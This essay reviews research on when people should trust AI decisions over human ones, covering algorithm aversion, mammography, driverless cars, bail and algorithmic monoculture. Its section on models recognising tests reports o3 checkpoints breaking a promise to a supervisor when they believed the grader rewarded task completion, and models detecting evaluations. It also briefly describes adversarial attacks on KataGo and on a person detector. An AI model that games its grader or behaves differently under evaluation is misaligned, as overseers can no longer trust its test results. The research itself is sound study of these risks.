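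How much a mistake should count against a system depends on how much more often bad systems make it than good ones, and people seem to misjudge this. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI by what humans find easy or hard, so a failure on an easy task seems to reveal a great deal about its overall performance. In their laboratory experiments, this predictably distorted people's beliefs and could lead them to use AI when they shouldn't or avoid it when they should. The inference works for people, since someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do calculus. But an AI may fail at something a child can do and still be excellent at the task in hand, so the fact that a mistake looks idiotic is not by itself extra evidence of a flaw.

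### What the participants had seen

The participants who watched the model forecast MBA students' success saw 15 of its forecasts, and those who watched it rank states by airline passengers saw ten. Records of this length are enough to tell which system it is in the running example, where the two possible systems are very different, but forecasting students' success is a much noisier task. Of the people who saw both forecasters, only 61 of 90 in Study 1 and 60 of 89 in Study 4 saw the model make the smaller average error.

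The rest had some evidence in favour of the human, but it was weak. The worse forecaster can easily come out ahead over 15 forecasts in a task like this, and the researchers had told these participants that analysts built the model from data on hundreds of past students. Still, it wasn't foolish for a participant who had just beaten the model over 15 rounds to bet on doing so again.

That excuse rarely applies in the airline studies, where 324 of the 356 people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, usually by a wide margin. Fear of a hidden flaw is also a weak justification. The paid forecast concerned another of the same 50 states, so nothing suggested that the model would face unfamiliar conditions.

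In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.92. Among people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own, the ratings were 3.36 and 2.90. Trusting the model less after seeing it make mistakes was reasonable. But these participants had also seen that their own errors were about twice as large, and this hardly affected their confidence in themselves. On average, they still had more confidence in the model than in themselves, yet they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen its forecasts.

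They therefore erred mainly in how they updated their beliefs about the human. Their choices also kept them from earning the larger bonus, which they presumably wanted, though the difference was only about 20 cents.

### The hope of being exactly right

Perhaps they wanted more than the bonus. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue from nine studies with 4,820 participants that people care a great deal about whether a forecast is almost perfect, but much less about the size of larger errors. An error of 2 seems much worse than no error, while an error of 12 seems little worse than an error of 10.

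Suppose someone's dissatisfaction with a forecast is the square root of its error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 gives a dissatisfaction of 2. A human forecaster is right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 5, but the average dissatisfaction is only about 1.6 (half of √10). This person will prefer the human and be consistent in doing so.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that participants chose whichever method they thought was more likely to give a near-perfect answer, and that they preferred a method with more variable performance when all else was equal. In one experiment, according to Chicago Booth, where both researchers worked, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, the researchers made the task less predictable,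 which lowered the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast even though it always used the best possible strategy. Participants then became more likely to rely on themselves, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

Such a preference is sensible when a near miss is worth no more than a large error. In a contest that rewards only the closest guess, minimising average error is the wrong strategy. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) suggests that people may pick up the habit from contests that reward only the top performers, or may want to outrank others or show mastery. A less flattering possible explanation is that people perceive or remember large errors too coarsely to tell them apart.

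Someone with a good reason to want exact answers can still be wrong about who is more likely to give them. In the original experiments, participants who chose the human because they wanted near-perfect forecasts made this mistake. The model's forecasts earned more than the human's in Study 1, which paid only for close forecasts, and in the airline studies, which paid a $1 bonus for a perfect forecast and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

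A person could sometimes be exactly right more often than a model. Dietvorst describes a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, mostly high ones. A conventional model that minimises squared error will predict the mean, 3.2, so it will never be exactly right. A person who guesses 5, the most common result, often will be. But a programmer can have the model predict 5 too, and one finding from Dietvorst's 16 studies was that people preferred models built to match their own attitude to error. Wanting exact answers is therefore a reason to want a different algorithm, and gives little support to choosing a human.

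It also doesn't justify choosing the people in the running example. Each decision there is either right or wrong, and the AI is more likely to be right. Over all 1,000 decisions, the AI is the riskier choice, since it will very likely make about 38 mistakes but has a small chance of making about 600. Someone who cares less and less about each further mistake should find that gamble attractive. Preferring the people because 600 mistakes at once would be a disaster requires the opposite attitude, that further mistakes matter more as they accumulate. A person can hold both attitudes about different things, but can't use both to defend the same choice.

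### When other people bear the errors

The forecaster with the square-root attitude might be a doctor setting the dose of a drug. The algorithm's doses are always off by 4 units, which does no harm. The doctor's are exactly right half the time and off by 10 units the other half, which is dangerous. The doctor enjoys being exactly right, but the patient bears the large errors and has no reason to share the doctor's attitude to them. Harm to a body often grows faster than the size of the error, and then the patient should give large errors extra weight, whereas the doctor's attitude discounts them.

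A taste for risk is thus easiest to defend when people gamble with their own money or time, and hard to defend when they decide for others without their agreement. Dietvorst and Bharti are mostly concerned with the harm to others. They cite research, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, suggesting that adopting self-driving cars early could save hundreds of thousands of lives. A driver who refuses one in the hope of driving perfectly also puts passengers and pedestrians at risk.

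People can also defeat their aims by comparing an algorithm with their performance goal instead of with the human alternative. In a further study that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. Rejecting the algorithm doesn't help them meet their goal if the human falls short of it even more often.

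An exception arises when nobody has to make the decision. A hospital that can postpone an operation, or a commander who can hold fire, may fairly require a level of accuracy that neither the human nor the machine reaches. But this is a reason to wait rather than to choose the human, who falls further short of that level than the machine does.

### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

A professional who knows that an algorithm is better and does not seek risk may still have good reason to overrule it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this can happen, using a model in which a worker must predict which of two outcomes will occur. Half the workers are high-skill and more accurate than the algorithm, and half are low-skill and less accurate. Workers know which kind they are, but their manager doesn't. The worker wants to appear high-skill to the manager, who sees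 the algorithm's prediction, the worker's forecast and finally the outcome.

The firm would do best if low-skill workers copied the algorithm and high-skill workers trusted themselves, but this arrangement is unstable. If only high-skill workers ever disagreed with the algorithm, disagreeing would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the forecast turned out wrong, so every worker would want to disagree. Weitzner proves that in the only stable arrangement where forecasts reveal anything about skill, high-skill workers always give their own view, and low-skill workers sometimes do so even though they know the algorithm is better. Low-skill workers disagree just often enough that the gain in reputation balances the greater risk of being wrong.

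In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. When low-skill workers disagree with the algorithm, they adopt its prediction only about 1.5% of the time. For every 1,000 forecasts, the algorithm alone would make 400 mistakes, and ideal use of it would lead to 390. The workers, who can all see the algorithm's prediction, make about 415, almost the same number as without it.

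These workers have reasoned soundly from the evidence and served their own interests, but the firm ends up with 15 more mistakes than if it had used the algorithm alone. A manager who watched them might blame algorithm aversion and offer training on how accurate the algorithm is, but the training would be useless because the workers already know.

The same could happen in medicine. Weitzner cites research by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Such ratings could give doctors an incentive to overrule good recommendations, which would harm patients. In the model, hiding the algorithm's prediction from the manager would remove the incentive, but Weitzner points out that the people who maintain an algorithm will want to see its predictions. The incentive also depends on the belief that some workers can beat the algorithm.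 If everyone knew that no human could, overruling it would do little to make a worker look skilled.

### Checking only some of the machine's answers

Weitzner's workers know how good the algorithm is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies an overseer who wants to find out, such as a doctor who decides on biopsies with a machine's advice. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only when a biopsy takes place, so nobody checks the machine's advice when it clears a patient and the doctor agrees.

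Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, and that the machine is either good or mediocre. A good machine flags 90% of the patients with cancer and 10% of the healthy ones, while a mediocre one flags 70% and 20%. The doctor alone would suspect cancer in 80% and 15%, which is worse than the good machine but better than the mediocre one. The machine is in fact good, and at first the doctor trusts it and orders a biopsy for everyone it flags. Of every 1,000 patients, 140 have biopsies, of whom 45 have cancer and 95 are healthy.

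Each cancer the machine finds raises the odds that it is good rather than mediocre by a factor of 9/7. Each false alarm halves those odds, because a mediocre machine produces twice as many. A good machine produces about two false alarms for every cancer it finds, so the doctor steadily loses confidence in it even though it is working exactly as it should. It also correctly clears 855 healthy patients, while a mediocre machine would clear only 760, but the doctor misses this evidence because those results are never confirmed.

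When trust has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to ordering biopsies on personal suspicion. The results now test the machine's clearances as well as its alarms. The machine does well, so trust recovers until the doctor follows it again and the cycle restarts. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this can go on forever, with the doctor regularly overruling a better machine and never working out whether it is better. This happens only when cases that need action are rare enough, which for the two machines above means below about 23% of patients. If the machine is worse and cases that need action are common enough, the overseer may instead become wrongly convinced that the machine is better.

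All of this can happen even if the doctor doesn't dislike machines, so *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the researchers' own business school, ESMT Berlin, warns against attributing every override to algorithm aversion. But the doctor does make a mistake by not learning from the unchecked cases. De Véricourt and Gurkan show in their appendix that an overseer who also learns from those cases will eventually discover the truth. For example, the doctor could notice that the machine flags 140 patients in every 1,000, when a mediocre one would flag 225.

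If the overseer also mistrusts the machine and gives its errors far too much weight, the overseer stops wavering and wrongly becomes certain that the machine is the worse performer. In the original model, an overseer who learned the right answer in every case, whatever anyone had decided, would reach the correct belief. A hospital can't order a biopsy for every healthy patient, but it could find out later which of the patients it sent home had developed cancer and tell the doctors.

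## Whether a measured advantage in accuracy carries over to the next case

The usual argument for relying on a more accurate AI is that it made fewer mistakes than people did on past cases, and the next case is like those, so it is less likely than a person to get the next one wrong. This follows only if the test cases resemble the next one and the test measures what the decision is meant to achieve. The argument also requires that someone knows how all the cases turned out, including those where nobody acted, and that nobody is trying to fool the system.

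Anyone who prefers a human because one of these conditions fails has an instrumental reason, which disappears if the AI's advantage carries over. The mere possibility of failure isn't enough to justify choosing the human. In the running example, the AI remains the better choice unless the chance of a shared flaw exceeds one in nine.

### New hospitals and new scanners

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published tests of a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. The model could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital. The researchers measured the chance that the model would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it,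 where guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.86. At a third institution, where that clue was useless, the model scored 0.82.

More recent systems are better, but they can still do badly in some conditions. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran Google's mammography system on the scans of 115,973 British women screened in 2015 and 2016. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%.

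In 2023, researchers ran the system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. At one of the two services, it would have called back 11.3% of women for further tests, while the first human reader called back 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the system's threshold for suspicion. Its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services.

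The system ranked women by risk as well as before, but its threshold did not carry over. A screening service that had relied on the old results and switched straight to the AI would have called back more than twice as many women as its human readers did. It would have needed only a few weeks of its own data to notice the increase.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, reports an average score of 0.89 for systems working alone, on the same scale used for the pneumonia model. But it estimates that the score in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, so a hospital that knows only the average can't tell whether the system it buys will be excellent or mediocre there.

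### Predicting the wrong thing

An algorithm can also accurately predict something other than what matters. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

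Testing the algorithm's cost predictions would not have revealed this, because they were fairly accurate for both groups. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

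The case is a good reason to ask what an algorithm predicts, but a weaker reason to prefer a human. Nurses told to pick out next year's most expensive patients could have made the same mistake, and the remedy here was a better algorithm. The human has the advantage only when people work toward the real goal while the algorithm predicts a substitute for it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail presents a different problem because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to score the recommendation against. Researchers also can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

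In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used data from New York City to partly get around this problem. Cases there are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a group of lenient judges and a group of strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judges release 800, of whom 108 miss court.

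The researchers can now have the algorithm pick the 100 people with the highest predicted risk from the 900 whom the lenient judges released. If 45 of those 100 missed court, jailing them would have left 800 people free and 90 missed appearances, which is 18 fewer than under the strict judges, who jailed the same number. Every outcome in the comparison is known, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released. The method assumes that the lenient and strict judges were equally good at spotting risks that the file leaves out.

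Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the algorithm chose better than the judges. In one simulation, it cut crime (which here includes failing to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These larger claims are less secure than the comparison with strict judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. The researchers checked two obvious ones, violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could improve on both.

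Medicine has the same difficulty, but researchers can follow patients over time. Kelly and colleagues' system caught 91.3% of the cancers found in the screening round, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months. The shorter record also makes the human readers look far better than they were, because it leaves out the cancers they missed.

### Opponents

An enemy will deliberately change the conditions a system was trained for. In the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by watching Marines walk around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it unnoticed, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, one dressed as a fir tree, and two giggled as they moved along under a cardboard box, which a human sentry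 would probably have noticed.

A better average record doesn't guarantee a better decision in the next case. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. The following year, a related team tested several defences and found that newly trained attacking programs could get past all of them.

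People fall for tricks too, as when Serbian forces used dummy tanks to draw NATO bombs in 1999. The relevant comparison is how each decision-maker performs against an opponent who has studied it, and a test on ordinary images provides no evidence about that.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, it is right to overrule the formula because the hip cast is unmistakable, isn't included in the formula, and nearly settles whether he will go to the movies. Such facts are a good reason to want a human involved even when the formula has the better record. But a person who looks for them will also think they have found one when they haven't.

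Suppose that the AI in the running example makes its average of 60 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and that ten of these are true broken legs, which a human reviewer spots and corrects. The reviewer also overrules the AI in 40 cases that he or she mistakes for broken legs. The AI was right in about 38 of those cases and wrong in two, so overruling it adds 36 mistakes on balance. Even with the ten corrections, the total rises from 60 to 86. With ten true broken legs, the reviews do more harm than good if the reviewer acts on more than about 11 false ones.

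In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Using data from New York, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what judges would decide from the file. It chose better than the judges it imitated, which suggests that whatever else the judges noticed in court misled them more than it informed them.

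It can still be right to overrule the system because of a decisive fact, such as a hip cast when the system has predicted that someone will go to the cinema. Reviewers could be required to name the fact before they overrule the system, and someone could check later how often facts of that kind turned out to be decisive. Before long, a hunch that a defendant looks unreliable would probably no longer count as a reason to overrule it.

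### Results from clinics and roads

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the best medical evidence from real use, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

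The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often ones that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to epocrates' summary, *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than the rate without it, so the trial shows that AI support was not appreciably worse, but not that it reduced these cancers. Screening did catch a larger share of cancers with AI support (80.5%) than without it (73.8%).

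This is strong evidence for using AI to replace some of the radiologists' work. But at least one radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial did not test AI against a human. A woman who wants a radiologist to look at her mammogram is asking for something that every woman in the trial had.

Driverless cars come closer to a direct comparison, because nobody is at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2021 and 2024. The cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. Their rate of being rear-ended was also 40% lower than for human drivers, according to the abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*,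 which suggests that they don't avoid hitting others by braking so oddly that others hit them.

The advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes, though the sample was small. Waymo has since driven much further there, and its own figures, in *Safety Impact*, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 82% fewer across all five areas covered, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. By Waymo's count, the cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

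Insurance claims are a useful check because the people who file them have their own reasons to report damage. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), research covering 25.3 million miles found that autonomous vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

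The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it doesn't represent a sober, careful person's own record. Waymo says that nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, careful drivers. To match an 82% reduction, though, they would need less than a fifth of the average rate of injury crashes, which is a lot to assume about oneself. A better objection is that the cars haven't driven everywhere. Quartz (2026) notes that they use only urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. The record is therefore poor evidence about a mountain road in January, although it is good evidence about the next ride in Phoenix.

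### Models that can recognise a test

General-purpose language models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, so their measured accuracy may not carry over to the next case. Researchers who studied formulas in the past did not have to consider this possibility, and it does not arise with a mammography system, which cannot distinguish a test from a normal working day.

In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automated one) scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

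Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated a grader's preferences from those of company leaders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty, while the other's reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

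The copies from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A tester who saw only the late copy whose grader supposedly rewarded honesty would have recorded that it kept the promise 91% of the time, and badly misjudged what the model would do under a different grader. These were unreleased versions from one training run, so the percentages don't describe any product, but they show that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on what it has come to believe about the test.

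Test awareness makes this worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. How often they do so is hard to measure, because the ranking of models can change depending on which model produced the examples of ordinary use, and a prompt that brings out the ability in one model can leave another near chance. A model that recognises a test also may not behave differently in it. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

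How much this should worry a patient or a defendant depends on the task. If a question has a definite answer that the grader knows, a model scores well by being right, so its score is good evidence of its ability. The doubt is more serious where a wrong answer could still convince the grader, as in a long case report that nobody will check line by line, or where a model could score well by taking a shortcut it had promised not to take. Testers can avoid part of the problem by scoring real cases from ordinary use against what later happened, since there is then no separate test for the model to recognise and the score doesn't depend on a grader's taste.

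### Human records and what would settle the matter

Almost everything said here against the AI's record also applies to people. Every licensed driver passed a driving test knowing that the examiner was in the next seat. Employees learn what their managers reward, doctors move to hospitals with different patients, and judges never find out what the people they jailed would have done. Human mistakes are also usually less well recorded. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Companies that run driverless cars had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025, and they are still more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies. The first human readers in the British study missed more than half of the cancers that were eventually found, and no one would have known without 39 months of follow-up.

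It would be a mistake to discount the AI's error rate for these reasons and take the human's at face value. Human decision-makers do have one advantage, which is that we have long experience of how human abilities carry over to new conditions. We know roughly what passing a driving test implies about driving in the rain, for example. We would still have to find out how a new AI system's abilities carry over.

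Finding out can be cheap. Suppose that the organisation in the running example lets the AI judge its first 100 new cases silently while people make the actual decisions. A sound system will make about four mistakes and a flawed one about 60, so the organisation is practically certain to learn which it has bought. It then uses the AI if it is sound and the people if it isn't. Over all 1,000 decisions, the expected number of mistakes is

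10 + 0.9 × (0.96 × 37.5 + 0.04 × 100) = 46.

Using the AI from the start would lead to 60 on average, and refusing it to 100. Insisting on a local trial is therefore easy to justify on grounds of accuracy, but refusing the AI after a good trial is not. The calculation assumes that any flaw appears during the trial and that the outcomes become known quickly. If a flaw might appear only with a new scanner or the first snow, the checks have to continue after the trial.

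An advantage in accuracy is reasonably well established when the AI and the people it would replace have faced the same recent cases in the place where the decision will be made, and someone has scored both on how well they served the decision's purpose. The scoring must include cases where nobody acted, using follow-up or a comparison like the one with lenient judges. Where someone would gain from fooling the system, the testing must include attempts by skilled people to do so. Opacity makes an advantage harder to establish because outsiders may be unable to see what a system is responding to, but results on new cases can be substantial evidence even without an explanation.

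By this standard, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is established for the cities where its cars have driven most. In mammography, there is good evidence for an AI working with a radiologist and much less for an AI alone. The case for autonomous weapons is the weakest of the three. Their targets have strong reasons to deceive them, each battlefield differs from the last, and an attack can destroy the evidence of whom it hit. Showing that such a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would also require a reliable count of the soldier's mistakes, which armies rarely have.

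## Many decisions failing at once

Even if the AI remains more accurate on new cases, the organisation in the running example still faces a small chance of about 600 mistakes. Avoiding that risk would mean 40 more mistakes on average. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the number of mistakes can vary from its average, and on how much worse mistakes are when many happen at once.

### How far the total can stray

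Count a decision as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the probability of a mistake is p, the variance of one decision (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). If the errors in two decisions have a correlation of r, their covariance is rp(1 − p). The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. N decisions have N variances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the number of mistakes is

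Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The people err independently, so r is zero and the variance is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90. The standard deviation is its square root, about 9.5, so the people will almost always make between 70 and 130 mistakes.

The AI's errors are correlated because the flaw, if there is one, affects every decision. The covariance between two of its decisions equals the variance of its error rate across the two systems that the organisation might have bought:

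0.96 × 0.0375² + 0.04 × 0.6² − 0.06² ≈ 0.012.

Dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.06 × 0.94, gives a correlation of about 0.215. The term in square brackets is then about 216, and the standard deviation of the number of mistakes the AI makes is about 110.

The formula multiplies the correlation of 0.215 by 999, so even a much smaller correlation would have a large effect. A correlation of 0.01 would more than triple the people's standard deviation, to about 31.

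### When the spread matters

If every mistake does the same harm whatever else goes wrong, expected harm depends only on the average number of mistakes, and the AI makes 40 fewer.

Correlation counts against the AI when each further mistake does more harm than the one before. Suppose that X mistakes do X + kX² units of harm, where a larger k means that harm grows faster. The average of X² is the variance plus the square of the mean, which comes to 10,090 for the people and about 15,794 for the AI. The people do less expected harm if

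100 + 10,090k < 60 + 15,794k,

which is true when k exceeds about 0.007. At that value, each mistake does 1.7 units of harm in a batch of 100 and 5.2 units in a batch of 600. So on this formula the people are the better choice if a mistake is more than about three times as bad in the large batch as in the small one.

Harm might also jump, for example if 600 mistakes would force a hospital to close. A 4% chance of closure outweighs 40 ordinary mistakes if closing is worse than 1,000 of them (40/0.04). Either way, choosing the people is like buying insurance. If the AI would have been sound, which is 96% likely, the organisation makes about 62 extra mistakes for no benefit.

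Escalation between armed forces is probably the clearest case of harm that grows faster than the number of errors. A government can explain one mistaken attack as an accident and apologise, but 50 within an hour look like the start of a war. Hospitals have a limited number of beds, so patients wrongly sent home do worse if hundreds of them return in the same week. Lenders that use similar methods can all misjudge borrowers when the economy worsens, and each lender's losses then make the others' losses worse.

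By contrast, a wrong parking fine is about as annoying whether or not other drivers were wrongly fined too. Some shared mistakes are even easier to fix than scattered ones. When the mammography system in London called back too many women, researchers changed a single threshold. It would have been harder to correct a hundred radiologists with different bad habits.

If the organisation learns how each decision turned out before making many more, it will switch off a flawed system long before the 600th mistake. The mistakes can reach 600 only if decisions come faster than their results, as in a battle, or if results take years to appear, as in cancer screening.

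### Three judges against one machine

Independence can also make a group of people more accurate than an AI that beats each of them. Suppose that three people judge every case independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

An AI that is right 85% of the time makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 cases, while the panel makes 104. The panel is therefore more accurate, but using it means paying for three times as much human work.

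The gain depends on the judges being independent. If they effectively share one judgment in just under half of cases, perhaps because they all read the same misleading report, the panel is no better than the AI.

The argument also holds when some or all of the judges are AIs. If their errors were independent, a panel of two people and the AI would be right 91.2% of the time, and a panel of three AIs would be right 93.9% of the time. But asking one AI three times doesn't improve accuracy if it gives the same answer each time.

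### Why a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm has no hidden flaw and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can have its own people rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

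A small example shows the effect. There are three candidates, and only one is any good. A firm's own people put that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, independently of the other firm's people. The algorithm puts the good candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

| | Rival uses people | Rival uses the algorithm |
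|---|---|---|
| Firm uses people | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of getting the good candidate, compared with 44% if both had kept using people. If the algorithm ranks the good candidate last, both firms miss out, whereas with separate rankings one firm can still hire the candidate when the other gets the ranking wrong.

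Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, this can happen at any level of human accuracy, because there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off. In the example, the good candidate is most likely to get a job (91%) if one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses people, so the result doesn't show that people are better in general.

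*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that, in this kind of hiring game, letting firms choose for themselves can at worst halve the total value of the people hired. The result matters only where decision-makers draw on a common pool. One hospital's decision to send a patient home, for example, doesn't change which patients another hospital can treat.

### Being rejected everywhere by one system

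Monoculture also changes who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to ten lenders. If each lender's staff independently and wrongly refuse 10% of them, there will be about 1,000 wrongful refusals, but almost certainly nobody will be refused by all ten. If all ten lenders use one AI that wrongly refuses 6%, there will be only 600 wrongful refusals, but they will all fall on the same 60 people, who won't be able to borrow from any of the ten.

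Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that this difference matters morally. They say a single employer who rejects a good applicant for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces, usually doesn't wrong them. The employer has chosen badly by its own standards, but it didn't owe it to the applicant to pursue its own interests well. But when the same arbitrary rule shuts someone out of a large share of jobs or loans, the harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. They report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same firm's tool to screen candidates. Competing tools may not help much if their makers trained them on the same data.

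This reason applies even if the AI makes fewer mistakes, because it concerns how the mistakes are distributed. In the lending example, preferring human decision-makers means accepting 400 more wrongful refusals so that 60 people aren't refused everywhere. That seems worthwhile, since someone refused by one lender in ten can go to another.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that monoculture does not necessarily exclude more people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however the firms choose. Someone the first firm rejects may also be the next firm's top choice, because the first firm has already hired the person ranked above them. This reply is good for jobs and university places but much weaker for loans, because a lender can lend to everyone it trusts, so a shared error can reduce the number of people who get a loan.

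Hedden and Raghavan think another objection is more serious, namely that if everyone relies on one system and it underrates certain candidates, nobody hires them and nobody discovers the error. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking whichever had the better record so far. The population was less likely to identify the better option when everyone saw one shared record than when separate groups kept their own.

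### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different AI systems would solve these problems if the systems erred independently, but current language models don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones too.

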